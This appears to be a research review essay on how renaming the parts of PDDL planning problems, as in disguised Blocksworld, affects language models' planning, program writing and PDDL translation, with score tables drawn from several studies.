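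### Structures that survive new names

Renaming the parts of a planning problem guards against recall, but a model may still recognize the problem because a one-to-one renaming keeps every state and every move. Blocksworld is fairly easy to identify without its names. One of its five predicates takes no object (the hand is empty), three take one object and one takes two. Its four actions form two pairs, with the actions in each pair undoing each other, and every action changes whether the predicate that takes no object is true. A reader who knows Blocksworld could use this to work out which predicate means the hand is empty, and then identify the rest.

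In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the disguised tasks and found that the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It recognized Sokoban, for example, from a grid in which something pushes boxes. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

If Gemini 3.1 Pro depended on recognizing the original problems, the disguise should have lowered its scores much more in the four domains it never identified. The table gives the total scores for each group of domains, with 180 tasks per group. Each pair shows the plain score first, then the disguised score.

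| Model | Four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified | Share kept | Four domains it never identified | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104, 97 | 93% | 141, 134 | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105, 91 | 87% | 128, 112 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63, 56 | 89% | 98, 86 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 73, 43 | 59% | 132, 109 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50, 12 | 24% | 107, 81 | 76% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group. Of the 231 disguised tasks it solved, 134 came from domains it never identified. This is good evidence that it can plan without naming the original domain, and Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability is "not reducible to domain recall".

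Recognition may still have helped in the other four domains, despite the equal losses. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost far more tasks in those four than in the rest, so those domains may be especially hard to solve without familiar names. Gemini 3.1 Pro might also have lost many more than seven tasks there if it hadn't recognized the domains. But the paper describes recognition only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the other models may have recognized them too. The four domains also seem harder in general, since every model in the table solved fewer of their tasks even with plain names.

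The match between the two losses is also partly a coincidence, because in the identified group a gain of four tasks in Transport offset part of a loss of eleven tasks in the other three domains.

A model may recognize a domain without naming it, since it can use a familiar strategy without writing down where it comes from. Under some sets of disguised names, QwQ-32B's reasoning never mentioned Blocksworld, but its internal vectors for the disguised and plain actions still became more similar. The model may have been drawing on what it knew about blocks, but the vectors could also have become similar because the actions play the same roles in the rules.

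Researchers could learn more within one domain by running each disguised task many times and comparing the attempts in which the model names the domain with those in which it doesn't. They could also compare reasoning lengths. If recognition shortens Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning as much as it shortened QwQ-32B's, the disguise should add fewer tokens in Sokoban than in Childsnack, relative to the plain versions.

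### Models that recognize a domain only when asked

Some models can work out much of a disguise but don't do so in time to use it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, planned better after Obadinma and Zhu rewrote the problems using the model's own translations of the names. The table gives its Blocksworld scores, along with those of o4-mini. "Go to object" is a simple task in which the model walks to a particular object on a grid. The disguised names are the ones the researchers optimized to cause failures.

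| Task and model | Plain | Disguised | With the model's own translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 40% | 64% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 33% | 55% |
| Go to object, o4-mini | 100% | 60% | 98% |

On the grid task, o4-mini's translation recovered nearly all the lost points. In Blocksworld, the translations recovered a little under half for o4-mini and about two fifths for DeepSeek-R1.

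One reason is that the Blocksworld translations were less accurate. By Obadinma and Zhu's own figures, the models recovered about half of the names (49% for o4-mini and 53% for DeepSeek-R1), although the paper describes this as most of them. The grading, done by another language model, was also lenient, since 34% and 30% of the disguised names had been accepted as similar to the originals before any translation.

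These results suggest another explanation for the recent rise in disguised scores. Newer models may be no better at planning with strange names but more likely to recognize the original problem and translate the names before planning, which would raise their scores a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the domains it never identified make this unlikely to be the full explanation, but it could account for part of the gain in Blocksworld or Sokoban.

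### Is recognition a kind of abstract reasoning?

Researchers disagree about how to count a success that comes from recognition. Kharlapenko and colleagues treat it as different from the reasoning they wanted to study, so they left the random-string naming out of their analysis of QwQ-32B's vectors. For the other namings, they believe the model was trying to discover solutions and not "retrieving them from memory". Corrêa and colleagues accept that earlier exposure to similar tasks may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in the four domains it identified.

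But finding the match is itself demanding. A disguised Sokoban file shares almost no words with an ordinary one, apart from the fixed vocabulary of PDDL, so a model has to compare what the predicates and actions do. People are often bad at this, as Gunzelmann and Blessing found with the Tower of Hanoi and its variants. If one of their participants had realized halfway through that the monsters in a variant corresponded to the disks, we would probably call that good abstract reasoning.

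Mathematicians also solve new problems by showing that they are old ones in another form, and this counts as reasoning. But recognizing the original domain isn't enough to solve a disguised problem. GPT-4 solved only 10% of them even with a complete key to the disguise.

A defender of the retrieval view could reasonably reply that a model may recognize a disguised problem from the layout of its file. Changing the names in a PDDL file doesn't change the order of its lines, and many copies of Blocksworld list the same actions in the same order, with the same number of preconditions for each action. A model could learn this layout much as someone can recognize a form letter in a language they can't read. Researchers could check this by shuffling the actions, predicates and preconditions, which changes the layout but not the problem. If the model no longer recognized the problem, its earlier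 recognition would have depended on the layout.

People who disagree about whether solving a disguised puzzle shows abstract reasoning are partly talking about different steps. Working out that a set of strange rules describes Sokoban can require abstraction, while using a known Sokoban strategy afterwards requires much less. A high score obtained this way is evidence that the model can recognize a familiar problem under unfamiliar names, but only weak evidence that it could plan in a domain unlike any in its training data, which is what many people mean by "abstract reasoning" here.

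### Testing models on new domains

The three ways of succeeding should lead to different scores if the test includes unpublished domains. The table assumes that the problems are equally hard for a solver that uses only the rules.

| How the model succeeds | Published disguise | Fresh disguise of a known domain | Disguised new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving from the rules | High | High | High |
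| Recalling a published disguise | High | Low | Low |
| Recognizing the structure | High | High | Low |

Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote the 24 planning domains in *ALPSBench* by hand, ranging from running a laundromat to tracking the rotation of dice. They observe that chatbots now often reproduce entire known domains, such as Blocksworld, without being asked. They therefore require each of their domains to work differently from existing ones, and rule out "costuming", their word for giving an old domain new names.

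*ALPSBench* tests whether models can write and repair the rules of a domain, so it has no scores for planning under a disguise. It also requires clear names, which are very informative. Models that received only an action's name and parameters wrote its rules about as well as models that also received a one-line description. A new domain with clear names would therefore remove the familiar structure, but the names would still help models a lot, so researchers would have to disguise new domains too.

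New domains also stop being new after publication. Tantakoun and colleagues plan to release the English descriptions but keep the correct PDDL private, add domains regularly, and embed signals that would reveal whether a later model was trained on them. Secrecy is harder in a planning test because the prompt must include the full rules, which gives them to the company running the model on first use, so a regular supply of new domains would matter more than secrecy.

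The closest planning result comes from *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), which tested a small model (1.7 billion parameters) trained on planning problems. The model did well in the domains it had trained on but solved none of 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two older competition domains missing from its training set. Its plans used correct syntax and mostly respected the actions' preconditions, but they went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

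The paper presents this as strong evidence only for its own setting, and results from a model this small provide little evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, the model could follow unfamiliar rules without being able to use them to reach a goal, so a low score in a new domain may reflect the lack of a strategy rather than a misunderstanding of the rules. A test should record these two failures separately.

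### Changing one rule of a familiar domain

Another approach is to change a familiar domain slightly. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds one sentence to problems from Blocksworld and from a second domain about finding a coin in a house. One added rule is that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The addition often halved the models' scores. Even the score of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, dropped by around 30%.

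The lower scores have possible causes other than memorization, though Huang and colleagues offer these constraints as a remedy for it. In their example, the rule about the yellow block lengthens the plan from four actions to six. Other constraints change only the starting position or the goal, and some make the problem impossible. Many of these problems could be harder even for a model that planned entirely from the rules. Huang and colleagues also applied the constraints to a disguised Blocksworld, but the new names alone had "devastated" direct planning, which left little room to measure the effect of a changed rule.

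A sharper test would change a rule so that the known strategy fails while an equally short plan still works. Suppose putting a block down no longer makes it clear. A block that the hand puts on the table can then never move again, and nothing can go on top of it. This rules out the usual Blocksworld strategy of moving everything to the table and building from there, which Gemini 3.1 Pro often used.

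In the earlier problem, a, c and d are on the table, b is on c, and the goal is to have c on b.

| Step | Usual plan | Alternative plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b c | unstack b c |
| 2 | put-down b | stack b a |
| 3 | pick-up c | pick-up c |
| 4 | stack c b | stack c b |

Under the changed rule, the usual plan fails at the last step because b is no longer clear. The alternative plan puts b on a, where b stays clear, and reaches the goal in the same number of actions. A classical planner can check that each problem still has a solution and select those whose shortest plan hasn't become longer.

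The disguise makes this test much more informative. With plain names, a model could miss the change because it knows what "put down" usually means. Random strings rule out that explanation, so if the model still acts as though the missing effect were there, the most likely explanation is its knowledge of Blocksworld.

Researchers could detect when a model relies on the original rules by running a validator twice on every plan, once with the changed rules and once with the original ones. A plan that breaks the changed rules but works under the original ones suggests that the model recognized Blocksworld and stopped reading closely. Careless mistakes would sometimes look the same, so the researchers would also need a comparison domain that the model has never seen, with a similar change to its rules. They should give the model the unchanged problems as well, because some models may prefer a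 plan that works under both sets of rules even when the rules haven't changed.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to combine a disguise with a rule changed to defeat the known strategy, or to measure planning in newly invented domains under strange names. The first test would be easy to run, since it requires deleting only one effect from one action.

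## Renaming when a model is trained to plan, writes a program or writes the formal problem

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a general-purpose model the rules and asked it for a plan. A model can also learn from thousands of example plans, write a program that does the planning, or write the PDDL files for a classical planner. Renaming hurts performance much more in some of these uses than in others. GPT-4o solved none of 100 disguised Blocksworld problems when it planned by itself, but when it wrote PDDL files for a planner, the planner found correct plans for 70 of them.

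### Models fine-tuned on plans

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on eight domains with plain names. Each domain had 4,000 problems, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. The tests used 200 new problems per domain and measured whether each plan was executable, meaning that every action's preconditions were met along the way, and whether it was valid, meaning that it also reached the goal.

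| Test problems | Valid plans | Executable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 16 actions | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Blocksworld, 17 to 32 actions | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| Tower of Hanoi, not in training | 0% | 35% |
| Storage, not in training | 0% | 1% |
| Blocksworld, deceptive names | 0% | 0% |
| Logistics, deceptive names | 0% | 0% |

About a third of the fine-tuned model's plans for the Tower of Hanoi followed the rules, although that domain was not in its training. None of its plans for Blocksworld under new names did, although its training included 4,000 Blocksworld plans.

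Training changes that improved planning in two unseen domains didn't help under the disguise. Shuffling the order of the sentences in the training prompts raised the share of executable plans in those domains from 20.1% to 75.5%. When the model also had to write out each action's preconditions and effects, the share rose to 100%, though none of those plans reached the goal. Reinforcement learning produced valid plans for 12.5% of the unseen problems. Under the disguise, all eleven combinations of training methods scored 0% for both executable and valid plans, and five attempts per problem produced no valid plans either.

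The model failed because it wrote ordinary Blocksworld actions instead of the disguised ones. For example, it wrote "put down object 1" when the problem had no such object. It kept doing this even when the prompt supplied the first disguised action as a hint. Its actions often formed an executable sequence in plain Blocksworld, but the objects didn't match those in the disguised problem, so translating the action names back would not have made the plans correct.

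*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* optimistically interprets the result as the model connecting the disguised domain to the original. The prompt made that connection easy by keeping the sentence patterns of the plain version, so that "I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time" became "I can only attack or feast one object at a time". In training, that pattern had always led to the same four action names, so the model may have reacted to the sentences around the names without working out what the new names meant.

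The printed prompt also mistakenly defines an object as province if it doesn't crave any other object. The correct condition is that no other object craves it. This error could confuse a careful solver, but it can't explain plans written in the wrong vocabulary or the zero in Logistics.

Fine-tuning taught the model to answer in one vocabulary. It probably didn't destroy an existing ability, because Qwen2.5-32B, a newer and larger model without such training, also scored 0% with the standard deceptive names. A simple remedy to try would be giving each training problem its own random names, so that the model could no longer succeed by learning which words usually appear in a plan.

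### Programs that plan without names

A model can also write one program that solves every problem in a domain. In Blocksworld, such a program could start by moving every block to the table. The computer running the program tracks the state exactly, so the model only has to find a strategy and express it in code.

*Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Dan and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a domain and some training problems and asked it for a Python program. In one version, GPT-4 first summarized the domain and proposed a strategy in words. The researchers also tested the programs and sent errors back to GPT-4 to correct. They ran a renaming test as well, and later papers that repeat it describe the original result as a serious loss of performance.

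Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *GenePlan*, using a more elaborate method. They gave GPT-4o the domain and several earlier programs, with their scores and error messages, and it combined the programs into a new one. The system kept the ten best programs and repeated the process for ten generations. With plain names, the final programs solved all 30 test problems in each of eight domains. When they replaced the names with labels like "action1" and "predicate1", the final programs solved no problems in any domain.

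With plain names, GPT-4o needed only step-by-step prompting to write programs that solved every problem in seven of the eight domains, so evolving the programs was hardly necessary. Without those names, even ten generations of revision were not enough.

Murray and colleagues invented two of the domains, Trading and Research, so that they could not be in GPT-4o's training data. In Trading, agents gather resources, exchange them and deposit them in inventories. GPT-4o could not have memorized a solution to this domain, but it still needed the original names. Words like "deposit" and "inventory" probably suggested a sensible strategy, even though the formal rules contained everything a program needed. The experiment is close to the missing test of direct planning in new domains under strange names, but a score of zero could mean that GPT-4o misunderstood the rules, failed to find a strategy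 or wrote faulty code.

In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) got a much more mixed result. They used DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write two kinds of Python program. A policy picks an available action based on the current state. A value function estimates how far a state is from the goal, and a search program uses the estimates to decide which states to explore first.

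For each domain and kind of program, each model wrote ten programs. The researchers kept the one that did best on ten small problems and tested it on 90 others, many of them far larger, with 30 minutes for each. They then repeated the process with meaningless symbols, such as "p2" for a predicate and "o1" for an object. These are the numbers of problems solved out of 90:

| Domain | Policy, plain | Policy, symbols | Value function, plain | Value function, symbols |
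|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Childsnack | 11 | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Ferry | 90 | 90 | 59 | 61 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 63 | 70 |
| Rovers | 12 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Satellite | 90 | 6 | 60 | 48 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 | 32 | 30 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 46 | 63 |
| Transport | 90 | 89 | 55 | 42 |
| Total out of 900 | 563 | 424 | 397 | 406 |

Without names, the value functions' total rose by nine, but the policies lost a quarter of theirs. In slides about the work, Chen and colleagues say that performance did not degrade significantly, which is fair only for the value functions. The paper reports significant losses in Blocksworld and Satellite.

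Each entry in the table depends on a single program, so the test is closer to ten trials than to 900. A program with a good strategy usually solves every problem, and one without it solves very few. The fall from 90 to 1 in Blocksworld therefore means that one program worked and another didn't. The failure is still informative because the researchers chose the program from 30 candidates, and any candidate with a reliable strategy should have done well on the small problems and been chosen.

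The policy written from symbols solved 34 more problems in Rovers, but its plans were much longer, which makes the gain less impressive. When a policy crashes or chooses an unavailable action, Chen and colleagues' system picks an available action at random. We would expect long plans if the program often reached the goal through these random actions, though a poor strategy could produce them too.

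Value functions may also need less understanding of the domain. A program can count the unmet goals without any information about what they mean, and the search can make up for a crude estimate. A small renaming gap for value functions is therefore weaker evidence of abstract reasoning than a small gap for policies.

In Ferry, Miconic and Spanner, the programs written from symbols solved all 90 problems, which can't be luck. The models may have recognized these standard domains from their structure. The prompt also contained an example program for Gripper, a simple domain about carrying balls between rooms, and part of its approach could carry over to Ferry, which is similar. Even so, the models had to match meaningless symbols to the right steps in a strategy.

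Whether the model is a reasoning model also seems to matter. With plain names, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the winning policies in Miconic, Spanner and Transport. With symbols, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the winners in those three domains, and Gemini 2.0 Flash won only in Rovers and in Blocksworld, where its program solved one problem. The difference in models may be why GPT-4o failed completely in *GenePlan* while some of Chen and colleagues' policies succeeded. But Chen and colleagues also gave their models more help, since a policy only chooses among legal actions, whereas a *GenePlan* program has to produce the whole plan.

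### Translation into PDDL

In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, a model reads an English description and writes the PDDL domain and problem files. A classical planner then searches for a plan, and VAL checks it against the correct files. The table gives the number of correct plans out of 100 for this method and for direct planning. Both versions of the rules are written in PlanBench's list style.

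| Model | Writes PDDL, plain | Writes PDDL, disguised | Plans directly, plain | Plans directly, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 99 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 | 98 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 70 | 29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 54 | 86 | 21 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 95 | 96 | 74 |

For GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, renaming did far less damage to translation than to planning. Much of the translation is close to copying. The disguised description lists province, planet and harmony as the facts that "attack" requires, and the model has to write:

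```
:precondition (and (province ?ob) (planet ?ob) (harmony))
```

Writing the formal problem doesn't require knowing what "province" means, and neither does solving it with a planner. The study examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on the disguised version and found errors in the domain file, which contains the rules, in 16 of them. It found none in the initial state or goal.

GPT-4o mini is an exception, falling from 59 to 5. A planner found plans from 36 of its disguised versions, so most of those 36 files were usable PDDL that described the wrong problem.

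The two Gemma models did better under the disguise, and Gemma 2 9B rose from 10 to 99. One possible reason is that it wrote Blocksworld rules from memory, with mistakes, when the names were familiar, but had to copy the description when they were strange. Small differences in wording could also be responsible, since the plain description uses "block1" and "block2" while the disguised one uses "object" and "other object".

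The design makes such large swings more likely, because all 100 problems in each version came with the same description of the rules. A model that misread one sentence of it could fail nearly every time, so the scores are less reliable than those from 100 independent tests would be. The plain and disguised problems also came from different sets, but this matters less for translation than for planning, because in translation the planner does the search.

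Llama 3.1 70B scored zero in both versions when it wrote PDDL, so its scores can't show whether renaming had an effect. The Llama models often made syntax errors, such as writing "preconditions" for "precondition". Correcting syntax automatically is hard. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) tried eight methods with open models of under 50 billion parameters and found that forcing the output to follow a grammar lowered performance.

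The good results on disguised problems also depend on a description that lists every precondition and effect. With plain names and a more natural description, GPT-4o's score fell from 89 to 60 and Gemma 2 27B's from 80 to zero. Natural descriptions leave out facts that readers can infer, such as that a block on top of a stack is clear. Disguising a natural description would make the problem unfair, because nobody could infer the missing rule about "province" from ordinary knowledge.

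### Systems with translators and validators

When a planner does the search, a high score on a disguised domain shows that the model can translate rules, but it gives little evidence about whether the model can plan. Other kinds of help create the same problem.

A system might replace the strange names with familiar ones before the model starts planning. If the system already has the correct key, the score measures planning with plain names. If the model has to guess the key, as in Obadinma and Zhu's results with the models' own translations, the score depends on its ability both to recognize the domain and to plan.

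A validator that sends back errors gives the model information about the rules and more attempts. Stechly and colleagues found with GPT-4 that more attempts can raise a score even without the feedback. *EvoPlan*'s perfect scores on disguised Blocksworld therefore show what a model and a validator can do together, and the model's first plans would be a better measure of the model alone.

Validators can also be part of training. According to Murray and colleagues, Verma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on explicit reasoning about preconditions, effects and state changes, and combined this with external validation. The score of a model trained this way can still measure the model alone if no validator corrects its answers during the test.

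Someone who needs a correct plan should still use translators or validators. But the score of such a system on a disguised domain can't be compared directly with GPT-4's or o1-preview's score on PlanBench, because those models had no help in finding or correcting a plan.

### Why renaming affects some jobs more than others

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did three of these tasks. Without meaningful names, it failed completely at planning and at writing programs but still wrote mostly correct PDDL.

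Part of the reason is that some tasks use the strange names more often than others. The four Blocksworld actions have 27 preconditions and effects in total, and a model writing the domain file has to get each one right once. If its mistakes were independent, an accuracy of 98.7% on each would give a correct set of rules 70% of the time, which matches GPT-4o's score. A model that plans directly has to apply the rules at every step, so its renaming gap should grow with the length of the plan, while the domain file stays the same size.

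This can't explain GPT-4o's failure in *GenePlan*, because a correct program also applies the rules automatically. GPT-4o probably lacked a strategy. Names like "ferry" and "passenger" suggest what to do first, and without them the model has to work this out from the preconditions and effects. Reasoning models seem better at this, judging by the policies that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote when symbols replaced the names. But those policies were for well-known domains, so the models could have recognized the domains and recalled the strategy.

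*GenePlan*'s Trading and Research domains could help settle this. Researchers could replace the names in them with meaningless symbols, then ask a current reasoning model to plan, write a program and write the PDDL for the same problems. If the model wrote correct PDDL but failed to produce a working program or plan, its difficulty would be finding a strategy rather than reading the rules. If it succeeded at all three, neither familiar names nor a remembered solution could explain the result. Both domains are now public, so a model trained after their release would have to be tested on new ones.
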